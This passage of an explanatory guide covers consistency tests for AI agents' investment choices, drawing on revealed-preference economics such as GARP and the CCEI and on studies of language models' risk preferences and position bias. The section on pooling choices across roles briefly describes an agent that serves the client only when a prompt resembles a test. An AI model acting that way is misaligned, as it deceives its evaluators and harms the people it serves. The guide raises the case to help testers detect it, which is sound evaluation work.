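The agent in the bottom row changes its preferences more than the agent in the top row, but scores higher. This happens because a contradiction between two choices disappears as soon as we discount either comparison, so the CCEI depends only on the comparison that is easier to discount. The agent in the bottom row could have bought (6, 0) at the first prices for half its budget, but this comparison has no effect on its score.

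Polisson and Quah reply that the index has a clear interpretation in terms of cost. For any given utility function, we can calculate how much less the agent could have spent at each choice and still reached the same utility. A CCEI of 0.75 means that, under some well-behaved utility function, the agent wasted at most about 25% of its spending at each choice, and that no such function gives a lower limit that holds for every choice.

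For Record 2, one such function gives each bundle the smaller of *a* + 2*b* and 2*a* + *b*. Both of the agent's bundles then have a utility of 9. The bundle (3, 3) has the same utility and costs 9 credits at either set of prices, so the agent overspent by 3 credits each time. We could pick a different function to make one choice look better, but the other would look worse. If the agent maximises *s* log *a* + (1 − *s*) log *b* with *s* = 1/6, (2, 5) was the best bundle it could buy at the first prices. But at the second prices, it could have matched the utility of (5, 2) for about 4.1 credits instead of 12.

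Both sides can be right. Polisson and Quah's theorem gives the score a precise meaning. But it uses the utility function that makes the agent's worst choice look as good as possible, and we have no evidence that the agent was pursuing that function. Echenique is therefore right that we can't treat the shortfall as money the agent lost by its own standards. *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?* (2026), a study of household spending, likewise uses the CCEI but declines to interpret it as a loss of welfare.

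Even on Polisson and Quah's reading, the score describes the worst choice rather than the average one. Crawford and Pless (2026), in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, found a mean CCEI of 0.51 among 1,664 Danish households and concluded that they appear to waste almost half of their day-to-day budgets. That doesn't follow, because for any fixed utility function, a household with that score wasted about half its budget on at least one shopping day but could have shopped almost perfectly for the rest of the year.

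The money pump gives firmer grounds for talking about waste. In Record 2, the agent paid 24 credits for (2, 5) and (5, 2). Buying them in the opposite order would have cost 18. We can tell that it overpaid by 6 credits without knowing its utility function, provided that it doesn't matter which bundle it gets on which occasion. Lanier and colleagues prove a more general result. If the agent's utility is the same on every occasion and adds up across occasions, the most that a trader could extract without losing money in any round equals the least that the agent can have overspent in total. This total is also easy to calculate, unlike the mean money pump.

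People often can't tell two similar options apart, and Dziewulski (2018), in *Just-noticeable difference as a behavioural foundation of the critical cost-efficiency index*, uses this to interpret the score without involving waste. Someone may not notice the difference between one and two grains of sugar in a cup of coffee, or between two and three, but could easily tell one grain from a hundred. *Eliciting the just-noticeable difference*, a companion paper, points out that this is incompatible with maximising a utility function, because each option in a chain can seem as good as the next even when the first and last don't seem equally good.

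Dziewulski shows that the CCEI is equivalent to a particular measure of how much bundles must differ for the agent to notice. Roughly, a score of 0.95 means that, under some ranking, the agent almost never passed up a bundle that would still have been better after losing 5% of its contents. It may not have noticed smaller improvements. This explanation is plausible for a shopper who scores 0.95. It is less convincing for Record 2, where the agent would have had to overlook differences of 25% between bundles described in exact numbers.

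### A perfect score for inconsistent choices

The CCEI also has a technical flaw. It can equal 1 when GARP fails. Suppose an agent buys (4, 4) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1), spending 12 credits each time. At the first prices, (5, 2) would have cost only 9 credits, so (4, 4) is strictly revealed preferred to (5, 2). At the second prices, (4, 4) would have cost exactly 12 credits, so (5, 2) is revealed preferred to (4, 4). These choices violate GARP. But shrinking the budgets by any amount, however small, makes (4, 4) unaffordable at the second prices and removes the contradiction, so the CCEI is 1.

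Other indices avoid this problem, but a small change in the choices can make them jump. The money pump index for these choices is 3/24, or 0.125. If the agent had bought (4.02, 3.99) instead of (4, 4), it would have satisfied GARP, the money pump index would have fallen to zero, and the Houtman-Maks index would have risen from one half to 1. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) proves that the CCEI and the Varian index are continuous but inaccurate, while the Houtman-Maks index is accurate but discontinuous.

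Andrews proves that a tester can avoid the CCEI's flaw by drawing prices at random. The tester must draw each set of prices independently from a continuous range, with budgets that are fixed or drawn independently of the prices. The agent must spend its whole budget, and each choice must depend only on the prices and budget in that question. Under these conditions, with probability one, the CCEI equals 1 exactly when GARP holds.

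The proof works because the flaw requires a tie, in which a bundle from one question costs exactly the whole budget in another. For any given bundle, only a tiny share of possible prices produces a tie, and prices drawn at random from a continuous range have zero probability of being among them. Without ties, every comparison in a contradictory circle has some slack, so the circle remains after a small enough cut in the budgets, and the score must be below 1.

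Rounding prices to whole credits can bring the ties back. Because each choice must depend only on its own question, it makes sense to ask a language model each question in a fresh conversation, where its earlier answers can't influence the next one.

### What a score of 0.95 tells an evaluator

Suppose an AI agent scores 0.95 on a set of budget tasks. Then no fixed objective fits all of its choices exactly, but at least one comes close. Under that objective, each bundle the agent bought was at least as good as any bundle that was more than 5% cheaper.

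The score does not mean that the agent made the right choice 95% of the time or lost 5% of the money. It also doesn't show that the objective that nearly fits is the intended one, since Record 1 scores a perfect 1 but serves the investor badly. The evaluator can't tell from the score whether the agent made mistakes or changed its goal between choices.

The evaluator should also be careful about treating the score as a lasting trait of the agent, because in people it often isn't one. In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) asked 148 people to divide money between themselves and their best friend. Each person did the task twice in each of three versions, which used a diagram, a slider or a list of bundles. Agreement between CCEI scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, was only 0.43 to 0.52 for two attempts at the same version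 and about 0.4 between versions. Nitsch and colleagues think this is mainly because people's scores differ so little from one another, rather than because the measurements are noisy.

Scores may not carry over to other kinds of decision either. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared 1,055 people's supermarket purchases over two years with their investment choices in an experiment. People who were more consistent in the supermarket were no more consistent in the experiment.

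Researchers sometimes use 0.95 as a pass mark. According to Echenique, Hal Varian picked that number for "sentimental reasons". No single pass mark can work for every test, because the score depends on the questions as well as the agent.

Prices are one reason. Suppose an agent always spends everything on the more expensive asset, which is B on one occasion and A on the next. At our prices, it scores 0.5. If the prices were (1, 1.05) and (1.05, 1) instead, it would buy about 11.43 units each time, which would cost 11.43 credits at the other prices, and its score would be 0.952. The agent still reverses its choice completely, but it scores above the pass mark because the prices barely differ.

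The CCEI also depends on the number of choices, because adding choices can lower it but never raise it. Earlier studies of grocery purchases found mean scores of 0.97 and 0.99, far above the 0.51 that Crawford and Pless report. Those studies had about 25 monthly observations per household, while Crawford and Pless's Danish study had an average of 129 daily ones. They think this accounts for most of the difference. About 98% of the prices they needed were missing, because households had not bought those products on those days. Crawford and Pless filled the gaps with random draws from the prices observed for each product, which may also have contributed to the difference.

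*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that average human scores in comparable investment tasks range from 0.881 to 0.980, so 0.95 would be unremarkable for a person. A more useful comparison is with random choices from the same budgets. An agent that picks points uniformly at random on our two budgets scores at least 0.95 about 91% of the time, but only about 6% of the time if it faces each budget ten times.

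## Does an inconsistent record show mistakes or changing goals?

If a record violates GARP, the agent did not perfectly maximise a single utility function. It may have pursued one goal badly, or it may have made the best possible choice every time while its goal changed between choices. Crawford and Pless illustrate the problem with two diagrams of the same pair of purchases. In one, the shopper's preferences stay fixed, and the shopper misses cheaper bundles that would have been at least as good. In the other, both purchases are the best available, but the shopper's preferences change between them.

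### Two explanations of Record 2

Suppose the agent in Record 2 has the intended objective of maximising *a* × *b*. It should have spent 6 credits on each asset, but it spent 10 on the more expensive one. At prices (1, 2), it bought (2, 5), which gives a product of 10. It could have had the same product for about 8.9 credits by buying roughly (4.5, 2.2), so it wasted about 3 credits, as it did at the other prices. A misreading of the odds would produce exactly these purchases if the agent believed that state B had a probability of five sixths when it made its first choice, and that state A did when it made its second.

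Now suppose that the agent maximised *a* × *b*⁵ the first time and *a*⁵ × *b* the second time. Spending one sixth of the budget on A and the rest on B maximises the first objective and buys (2, 5). That bundle scores 6,250, while the investor's preferred bundle, (6, 3), scores only 1,458. With the exponents reversed, (5, 2) is the best bundle at the second prices, so on this account the agent made no mistakes.

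Both explanations fit because GARP tests two assumptions together: that the agent has a fixed goal, and that every choice maximises it. A violation shows that at least one is false, but not which. If we let the goal change between choices, we can always treat every choice as optimal, because any bundle that contains some of each asset is the best choice under some utility function. If we keep the goal fixed but allow mistakes, we can attribute any goal to the agent, including the intended one, by assuming large enough mistakes.

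Testing whether the agent overspent gives the same result as testing whether it chose the best bundle, so switching tests doesn't help. Polisson and Quah prove that there is a well-behaved utility function for which every choice is the best use of its budget exactly when there is one for which every choice is the cheapest way to reach its level of utility. Both conditions are equivalent to GARP.

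Crawford and Pless interpret violations as bad decisions, partly because they can measure overspending from prices and purchases, but would need to know what a household's preferences were to describe how they changed. This is a good practical reason, but it isn't evidence that preferences stayed the same. Crawford and Pless also found that households reporting more stress and money worries had higher CCEI scores, which they think may be because worried shoppers pay more attention to prices. But worried shoppers may also have steadier preferences, for instance because they stick to the same shopping list, so this finding is consistent with either interpretation.

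### Repeating the question and changing the context

An agent's later choices can help show whether its inconsistencies come from mistakes or changing goals. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) points out that inconsistencies caused by several goals should recur in a stable pattern, while those caused by random errors should not.

The simplest check is to repeat the same prices and budget in the same *context*, meaning the rest of the prompt. Suppose we ask the agent many times at prices (1, 2). If it has the intended objective and makes random slips, its purchases should scatter around (6, 3). If it switches at random between the two objectives above, the purchases should fall into two clusters, at (2, 5) and (10, 1). If it buys (2, 5) every time, the cause is stable and could be a goal or a mistake it always makes.

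We have to look at these purchases directly, because GARP cannot detect a contradiction between repeated choices from the same budget. Two bundles on the same budget line cost the same, so the agent could be indifferent between them.

The next step is to keep the budgets fixed and vary the context. Suppose one prompt calls the agent a pension manager and another calls it a trader, and it makes these choices:

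| | Pension manager | Trader |
|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | (2, 5) | (10, 1) |
| Prices (2, 1) | (1, 10) | (5, 2) |

The choices in each column satisfy GARP. As a pension manager, for example, the agent could have afforded (2, 5) when it bought (1, 10), but not the other way round. But the four choices together violate GARP, with a CCEI of 0.75, because they include both purchases from Record 2. This pattern suggests the agent has one goal as a pension manager and another as a trader. An agent that has one goal but makes random mistakes should contradict itself within each context as well as between them.

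A pooled test is also harder to pass, simply because it contains more choices. About 10% of the time, an agent that picks points at random on these budget lines will pass in both contexts but fail the pooled test. To guard against this, a tester can shuffle the context labels and run the tests again. If we swap the two choices in the bottom row of the table, the first column becomes Record 2 and fails. Four choices are too few for this comparison to mean much, but with a few dozen, a tester can see whether groups based on the real contexts are more consistent than groups formed at random.

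An agent's choices may differ clearly between contexts even if its goal stays the same. The word "trader" might lead the agent to expect state A, or the trader prompt might present the prices in a confusing way. If the agent makes a different but consistent mistake in each context, it can pass the test in each one and still fail when the choices are pooled. The comparison can therefore show that the inconsistency depends on context, but the tester needs other evidence to show that the agent's goal changes with context.

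People's choices often depend on context too. Liang cites a study by Einav and colleagues that looked at decisions in six financial domains. A single attitude to risk could explain the choices of just over 30% of the subjects.

### Counting the goals

A tester who doesn't know which features of the context matter can instead look for the smallest number of utility functions such that every choice maximises at least one of them.

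*Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) gives the example of a diner who orders chicken when the menu offers chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. No single ranking of the dishes fits both orders, but two rankings together do, one for menus with frog's legs and one for menus without. The diner has a sensible reason to use two rankings, because frog's legs on the menu may be a sign of a good kitchen.

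Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, apply the same idea to shopping data by dividing purchases into the fewest groups that each fit a single utility function. Four or five groups were enough for the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, with one observation per household. The groups therefore represent households with similar tastes rather than different goals within one agent, but the method works the same way on many choices by a single agent.

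Cosaert (2019) shows in *What Types are There?* how to turn the search into a colouring problem. We draw a dot for each choice and a line between any two choices that contradict each other, then colour the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. The smallest number of colours that works is the number of groups needed to separate all contradictory pairs. With more than two goods, a group may still contain a circle of three or more choices, so we would also need to check each group for these longer circles.

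In our table, the only contradictory pair is (2, 5) and (5, 2), so two colours are enough. The other two choices can take either colour, so there are four ways to divide the choices between two goals. All four satisfy GARP, but only one matches the contexts. Liang proves a more general result about rankings of a finite set of options. Choices alone can never single out a set of three or more rankings, even if the agent makes no errors. We may therefore learn how many goals the choices require without learning what the goals are.

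### Enough goals can explain anything

A more serious problem is that we can explain any record if we allow enough goals, because we could give each choice its own utility function. Echenique makes the same point about unstable preferences in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*.

Kalai and colleagues prove that *N* − 1 rankings of *N* options are always enough to explain an agent's choices from menus. Let *b* be any option that the agent does not pick from the full menu. Each of the other *N* − 1 options gets a ranking with that option first and *b* second. If the agent picks something other than *b*, the ranking with that option first explains the choice. If it picks *b*, at least one other option must be missing from the menu, and *b* is the best available option in the ranking that puts the missing one first.

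Kalai and colleagues also prove that as the number of options grows, almost every possible pattern of choices needs all *N* − 1 rankings. An explanation is therefore informative if it uses few goals, but with many goals it is close to a list of what the agent did. The number of rankings can also mislead because a simple rule may need several. If a diner always orders the second-cheapest wine on the list, we would need four rankings to explain the diner's choices from every possible list drawn from 16 wines, and none of them would describe the rule.

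Liang allows for both multiple goals and errors, and accepts another goal only if it explains enough additional choices. In the milk data, the best single utility function explains 321 of the 500 observations. A second explains 100 more, a third 53, a fourth 18 and a fifth 8. If we expect errors in about 5% of choices, each new goal should explain at least 25 observations, so we would stop at three. Liang concludes that the last two groups are probably errors.

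Liang proves that, with enough data, this method finds the right number of goals if errors are rare and the goals conflict often enough. The tester must still supply a plausible error rate, and a different rate can give a different answer.

A tester who has recorded the context of each choice can also check for changing goals by predicting new choices. Liang simulated an agent that had opposite rankings in two contexts and almost never made errors. After 20 choices, the best single ranking predicted 47% of new choices, while a method that could assign a ranking to each context predicted up to 95%. Liang then simulated an agent that had the same ranking in five contexts but made frequent errors. Fitting each context separately predicted 64% of new choices, while penalising extra rankings raised this to as much as 84%. It is therefore reasonable to assume separate goals if they improve predictions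 of choices that the tester did not use to find them.

Seror (2024), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, used a partition of this kind to compare language models. He mixed answers to moral questions from seven models, divided each mixture into groups that satisfied GARP, and counted how often each pair of models ended up in the same group. The figures ranged from 24% to 48%, with a higher figure meaning that the two models answered more alike. Seror did not use the method to look for several goals within one model.

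### Which choices belong to the same agent?

All these tests assume that we know which choices were made by the same agent. With a person, this is usually obvious. But a language model can play a cautious accountant in one conversation and a reckless gambler in the next, and it is less clear whether we should expect their choices to be consistent with each other.

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between pairs of tasks and estimated a utility for each task. When they prompted Gemma-3-27B to play an evil character, its utilities correlated slightly negatively (−0.15) with those of the default assistant. A test that pooled the two sets of choices would count many of the differences between them as inconsistency, although the model was following its prompts.

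However, the characters seem to evaluate options in partly the same way internally, even though they rank them differently. Gilg and colleagues found a pattern in the model's internal activity that predicted the assistant's choices and, weakly, the evil character's choices (a correlation of 0.24). When they strengthened this pattern for one task and weakened it for the other, the model's choices shifted strongly under every character they tried. They found no clear sign of a single set of preferences underlying the characters' choices.

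Andrews recommends giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing each role's answers for consistency separately. GARP concerns the choices of a single decision-maker, and he thinks it is unclear whether a model's answers should agree across roles. For example, an adviser to a retired client should recommend different investments from an adviser to a young saver. But Andrews does count it as a violation if a model contradicts itself because the tester paraphrased a question.

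There is also a good case for testing across roles. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argue that it is easier to trust an agent if we know that its behaviour given one set of reasons helps predict its behaviour given others. Earlier researchers had used forced choices to argue that language models have stable values. Ajayi and colleagues varied the details of those choices and concluded that the earlier researchers may have overstated how coherent the models are. Models that had time to reason were less incoherent.

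Testing only within roles can also hide the failures that matter most to an evaluator. An agent that serves the client when the prompt resembles a test and pursues another goal otherwise would get a perfect score in both settings. If we define roles narrowly enough, every record will pass, for the same reason that enough utility functions can explain any set of choices.

We should pool choices from two roles only when the intended objective is the same in both. Our investor wants the same thing whether the prompt calls the agent a broker or an assistant, so we should pool those choices. If the prompt introduces a different client with a different attitude to risk, we should test the choices separately. We need to decide this before seeing the results, because otherwise we could easily explain away a violation by saying that the roles were different. If the agent's choices pass the test in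 each role separately but fail when pooled, the agent must have chosen badly for the investor in at least one of the roles.

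## How much inconsistency can random error explain?

So far, we have counted every contradiction as a violation of GARP, whatever caused it. But an agent with a fixed goal may enter the wrong choice or misread a price, or the tester may write down the wrong number. Economists call the difference between the intended choice or actual price and the one recorded or perceived *measurement error*. If the errors are random, we can calculate how large they would have to be to explain the contradictions in a record, and then ask whether errors of that size are plausible.

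### Why an exact test rejects too often

Suppose an agent buys exactly the right bundle 90% of the time and otherwise picks a random point on its budget line. If it faces each of our two budgets ten times, it will violate GARP about 8% of the time. This rises to 67% with 50 rounds per budget and 93% with 100, even though the agent's error rate stays the same. We wanted more questions in order to detect agents with no goal, but more questions also make an agent that has a goal and occasionally errs more likely to fail the test.

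Dembo (2019) proves a general version of this result in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*. If the tester draws overlapping budgets at random and the agent's errors can create contradictions, the probability that the agent's choices are all consistent with one another approaches zero as the number of choices grows, however rare the errors are.

Errors in the data can make consistent choices look inconsistent, even in short records. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2017) simulated households that planned their spending consistently over time but whose reported purchases contained errors. An exact test of consistent planning wrongly rejected 79.4% of them.

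Efficiency scores don't solve this, because they are poor measures of how often an agent errs. Dembo shows that with enough choices, the CCEI depends only on which errors are possible, not on how common they are. On our budgets, an agent that picks at random 1% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time would both eventually score close to 0.5. The Houtman-Maks index underestimates the number of errors, because many errors are consistent with the agent's other choices. On our budgets, this is true of two thirds of random choices.

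### Varian's test

In 1985, Hal Varian proposed a test that allows for error. We look for the smallest change to the recorded choices that would make them satisfy GARP, and compare it with the errors we would expect. According to Aguiar and Kashaev, the test assumes that the prices are exact and that the errors in the quantities are normally distributed with a known variance.

If the agent's true choices were consistent, undoing its actual errors would restore consistency, so the smallest change that restores consistency can't be larger than those errors. The sum of squared errors, divided by their variance, follows a chi-squared distribution, so we can calculate the value it exceeds only 5% of the time. If even the smallest change, measured the same way, exceeds that value, we reject the hypothesis that the agent was maximising a utility function and made only errors of this kind.

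In Record 2, the agent bought (2, 5) at prices (1, 2) and (5, 2) at prices (2, 1). Suppose first that the recorded quantities are wrong, so the agent may not have spent exactly 12 credits. At the first prices, (2, 5) costs 3 credits more than (5, 2). We can close the gap by taking 0.3 units of A and 0.6 units of B from the first bundle and adding them to the second. Both bundles then cost 10.5 credits at the first prices, and any further change in the same direction removes the contradiction. The total displacement, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, is about 0.95.

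Now suppose that the record is accurate but the agent made errors in carrying out its choices. The agent still spent 12 credits each time, so its intended bundles must lie on the same budget lines. Moving the first bundle along its line doesn't change its cost at the first prices. To make the second bundle unaffordable at those prices, we have to move it about 2.24 units, from (5, 2) to just past (4, 4), where the lines cross. By symmetry, we would have to move the first bundle the same distance if we moved it instead.

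| | Misrecorded quantities | Slips along the budget line |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest consistent choices | (1.7, 4.4) and (5.3, 2.6) | (2, 5) and (4, 4) |
| Total displacement | 0.95 | 2.24 |
| Sum of squared changes | 0.9 | 5 |
| Cut-off at the 5% level | 9.49 | 5.99 |
| Standard deviation below which we reject | 0.31 | 0.91 |

The cut-offs differ because misrecording involves four errors, one for each quantity, while a slip along a line involves one error for each choice.

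If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 units, the variance is 0.25. For misrecorded quantities, the test statistic is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, so we don't reject. For slips, it is 5/0.25 = 20, so we do. The result for the same record therefore depends on which kind of error we assume. When a program copies a language model's answer straight into a file, misrecording is implausible, so we use the larger displacement, the one for slips.

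### A test that needs only the average error

For people, testers rarely know the variance of the errors or the shape of their distribution. Aguiar and Kashaev developed a test that requires neither. It combines the choices of many subjects and works as follows:

1. Start from the *first-order conditions* for maximising utility. At the best affordable bundle, one more credit adds the same utility whichever of the purchased goods the agent spends it on. The extra utility from one more unit of a good therefore equals the good's price times λₜ, the multiplier in the Afriat inequalities.
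2. Remove the unknown utility function. With λₜ times the prices as its slope at each chosen bundle, a concave function must satisfy the Afriat inequalities, which involve only one utility and one multiplier for each choice.
3. Allow for errors. The inequalities must hold for the true choices and prices, which are the observed ones minus the errors. By itself, this rules nothing out, because large enough errors can explain any record. The test therefore also requires the errors to average to zero across subjects. In the experiment described below, this must hold for each good in each round.
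4. Simulate the errors. For each subject, a computer draws many possible sets of errors that would make the subject's true choices perfectly consistent. It then gives these draws different weights, using the same rule for every subject, to bring the average error as close to zero as possible. The test statistic measures how far from zero the average remains, relative to how much it would vary by chance.

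The last step uses a method developed by the econometrician Susanne Schennach. She proved that if any weighting of the draws brings the average to zero, so does one from a particular family with a simple formula. The computer therefore only has to search that family, rather than the infinitely many possible weightings.

The requirement that errors average zero can rule out slips as an explanation for inconsistent choices. Suppose every agent in a population spends 11 of its 12 credits on the more expensive asset in both rounds, buying 5.5 units each time. If an agent's intended choices were consistent, it meant to buy at most 4 units of that asset in at least one round, so it bought at least 1.5 units too many in that round. At least half the agents must therefore have overbought by that much in the same round. For that round's errors to average zero, the other agents would need to have bought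 at least 1.5 units too few on average. But 12 credits buy only 6 units of the expensive asset, so no agent can have bought more than 0.5 units too few.

Misread prices could explain the same choices. In the first round, half of the agents might have thought the cheaper asset cost 1.85 credits instead of 1, while the other half thought it cost 0.15. In the second round, the two halves could have swapped errors. With small errors in the other price to keep spending at 12 credits, every agent would be consistent and the average perceived prices would be correct. These errors are implausibly large for prices given as numbers, but the test allows them because it restricts only the average error.

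A test that allows for random error can still reject consistency. Aguiar and Kashaev applied one to the spending of 185 people living alone and 2,004 couples in Spain, assuming that errors in reported purchases left average total spending correct. A test that allowed no errors had rejected consistent planning over time for 84.3% of the single people and 89.8% of the couples. When they allowed for errors, they could not reject consistent planning for the single people, but strongly rejected it for the couples. A plausible reason is that two people who each plan consistently may not do so when they decide together.

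### Slips or misread prices?

Aguiar and Kashaev also reanalysed a portfolio experiment by Ahn, Choi, Gale and Kariv, in which 154 people each made 50 choices among three assets. For each choice, subjects had 100 tokens to spend and used a mouse or the arrow keys to pick a point on a picture of a three-dimensional budget. Only 20 of the subjects (13%) satisfied GARP exactly, a figure Dembo and colleagues also report in *Ever since Ellsberg*.

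With three assets and 50 rounds, the zero-average requirement imposes 150 conditions, and the cut-off for the test statistic is about 179.6. When Aguiar and Kashaev allowed only slips in choice, the statistic was 299.1, so they strongly rejected utility maximisation. When they allowed only misperceived prices, it was 17.9, so they could not reject utility maximisation. They conclude that misperceived prices are probably the main source of error in experiments of this type.

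The rejection shows that slips that average to zero can't account for the contradictions. The failure to reject is weaker evidence. The statistic is far below the cut-off, so misperceived prices easily explain the data, but that may be because people did misread the picture or because the assumption allows so much. As the example above shows, the assumption can account for choices that few people would call sensible.

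We also need evidence that the errors average to zero. Aguiar and Kashaev tested this for slips with another experiment, in which 23 people tried to click on a target on a budget line. Over 27 rounds, the average miss differed significantly from zero for only one good in one round. For errors about prices, they had only indirect evidence from 25 people who tried to find given coordinates on a budget line, and they could not check whether the errors depended on the true prices. With so few people, the tests could easily have missed a modest bias.

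The result means that the choices of the population from which the subjects came could have been made by people who each maximised some utility function but misread prices. It doesn't show which of the 154 subjects did so, and we can't use it to conclude that a particular agent's inconsistencies are only mistakes. A tester could treat separate runs of a language model as the subjects, but the test allows every subject to have a different utility function, so the model could pass even if it pursued a different goal in each run.

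Dembo's method uses the pattern of contradictions among a single agent's choices to estimate its error rate. It assumes that the agent makes random errors at some fixed rate below 50% and otherwise makes its true choice. If the true choices come from one ranking, they can't contradict each other, so every contradiction must involve at least one error. Choices that contradict many others are the most likely to be errors. Among 47 people in an earlier portfolio experiment, the middle half had estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5%.

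These estimates show how often each person must have erred if they had a fixed goal. The method assumes a fixed goal, so the estimates aren't evidence that the person had one. The method is also meant for occasional errors, and Dembo notes that it doesn't suit errors that persist throughout an experiment, such as rounding.

### Measuring the noise in a language model

With a language model, we can measure random error directly by asking the same question many times in fresh conversations. This gives us the variance that Varian's test requires. Suppose a model's answers scatter along each budget line with a standard deviation of 1 unit. If we ask once at each set of prices and get Record 2, slips could explain it, since the test statistic is 5 and the cut-off is 5.99. But suppose we ask 100 times at each set of prices and the average purchases are still (2, 5) and (5, 2). The standard deviation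 of each average is only 0.1, so the statistic is 500, and random slips are no longer a credible explanation. (We should look at the individual answers too, because an average can hide a mixture of two goals.)

In the simplest case, we can describe the noise exactly. A language model gives every possible next *token*, or fragment of text, a score called a *logit*. If *u*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the model produces that token with probability

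*P*(*i*) = exp(*u*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*u*ⱼ/τ)

where the sum covers all the tokens and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that when a model answers with a single token, such as "A" or "B", this is exactly the *conditional logit model* that the economist Daniel McFadden developed to describe people's choices.

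In McFadden's model, each option has a fixed utility plus a random shock, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic curve, so the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_A − *u*_B)/τ))

which is what the formula for tokens gives when A and B are the only possible answers. Buchanan and Foster prove that the match holds for any number of options, with the scores as the utilities and the temperature as the size of the shocks. If A scores 1 point higher than B, for example, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.5.

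Economists studying people must assume a distribution for the shocks and then infer the utilities from choices. If a language model's internal workings are public, they can read its scores directly, and the way it generates text determines the distribution of the shocks. However, the formula covers only a single token. A language model needs several tokens to write a bundle such as (2, 5) and may reason at length first, so its answers to budget tasks need not follow a logit model. We can still measure how much the answers vary by repeating the question.

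The result also doesn't show what the scores represent. They are scores for the tokens "A" and "B" in a particular prompt, and a model might give "A" a high score because it favours the portfolio labelled A or because it tends to answer "A" whichever portfolio has that label.

### Fitted preferences

Buchanan and Foster tested 12 models that answer without reasoning first. Each question offered two portfolios, described by their expected return μ and standard deviation σ in percent, and the model had to answer with one letter. The researchers assumed that a portfolio's utility is

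μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. They also estimated a scale, κ, that says how many points of score each point of utility is worth. In this way, they separated what a model prefers from how reliably it chooses it.

Every model had a positive β, with estimates ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. A portfolio with a 10% return and a 30% standard deviation has more utility than one with a 5% return and a 10% standard deviation if β is below about 0.0057. Going by the fitted values, Qwen 3 (8B) would pick the riskier portfolio 67% of the time and Ministral 3 (8B) 38% of the time, ignoring any effect of the order of the options.

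The scale varied much more. When one portfolio is better by 1 point of utility, the fitted model for Gemma 4 (31B) picks it 81% of the time at a temperature of 1, while the one for Llama 3.1 (8B) picks it 51% of the time. Llama's choices between similar portfolios are therefore nearly random, although it has a measurable preference.

To check that the method can recover a known goal, Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 (8B) to have a β of 0.0001 and another to have a β of 0.0045. On questions that the copies had not seen in training, the method's estimates were 0.000087 and 0.00456.

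For some of the untrained models, though, the estimates depended heavily on the prompt's wording. Ministral's β fell from 0.0114 to 0.0043 under two other versions of the prompt, low enough that it would prefer the riskier portfolio in our example. Llama 3.1 (8B)'s fell from 0.0091 to 0.0002 when the prompt presented the same facts more compactly. For these models, a single prompt is a poor basis for estimating a stable attitude to risk.

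### Labels and positions

When one portfolio had both a higher return and less risk, all 12 models favoured it. The models also rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. They did much worse when the researchers changed something that should not matter.

When both options were the same portfolio, most of the models strongly favoured one letter, and several picked it almost every time. This does no harm by itself, since the user gets the same portfolio either way. But the position of the options also affected choices between different portfolios. Buchanan and Foster showed seven of the models each pair twice, with the portfolios swapped the second time, and counted how often a model picked the same position both times:

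| Type of choice | Decided by position |
|---|---|
| One portfolio clearly better | 0% |
| Higher return against lower risk | 14% |
| Portfolios of roughly equal utility | 42% |

Adding a third portfolio that was worse than the original two also changed the odds between them, which can't happen in a logit model with fixed utilities. The effect was largest for Gemma 4 (31B), even though that model was the most reliable at picking the portfolio with more utility.

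These failures are systematic. Suppose two portfolios are equally good, but a model adds 1 point to the score of whichever comes first. At a temperature of 1, it will pick the first portfolio 73% of the time. Repeating the question a thousand times would give us a more precise estimate of that rate, but wouldn't move it towards 50%. Similarly, if a model always shifted a credit or two towards the first asset in a budget task, its errors would not average to zero, so the central assumption of Aguiar and Kashaev's test would be false. We could also mistake errors that repeat in the same direction for a different goal.

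A tester can cancel a position effect by presenting the options in both orders. In the original order, the score of "A" minus the score of "B" equals the difference in utility plus the bonus for coming first. In the swapped order, the difference in utility changes sign but the bonus doesn't. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the bonus, and halving the result gives the difference in utility. Buchanan and Foster used this correction in their estimates.

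The correction works only if the bonus is the same in both orders, and only for effects that the tester has thought of. It would not have removed the effect of wording on Ministral and Llama. Reasoning before choosing can also increase the bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the position effect grew in all four and reversed direction in one. It grew by more than the scale κ did, so more decisive choices alone do not explain the increase.

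### Why zero temperature doesn't remove error

Testers often set the temperature to zero to make their results reproducible. This removes the random shocks in drawing tokens, so the model always produces the token with the highest score. The scores don't change, so any errors in them remain.

Suppose portfolio B is better than portfolio A by half a point, but A gets a 1-point bonus for coming first, so A's total score is half a point higher. At a temperature of 1, the model wrongly picks A 62% of the time, and a tester who repeats the question will see from the mixed answers that the choice is uncertain. At a temperature of zero, the model picks A every time, so the mistake is more frequent and repeating the question no longer reveals the uncertainty.

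At zero temperature, a model's answers also don't show how strong its preferences are, because it picks the same option whether that option leads by a hundredth of a point or by ten points. A small change in wording could reverse the choice when the lead is small, but probably not when it is large. A model can therefore answer each question the same way every time and still contradict itself across questions.

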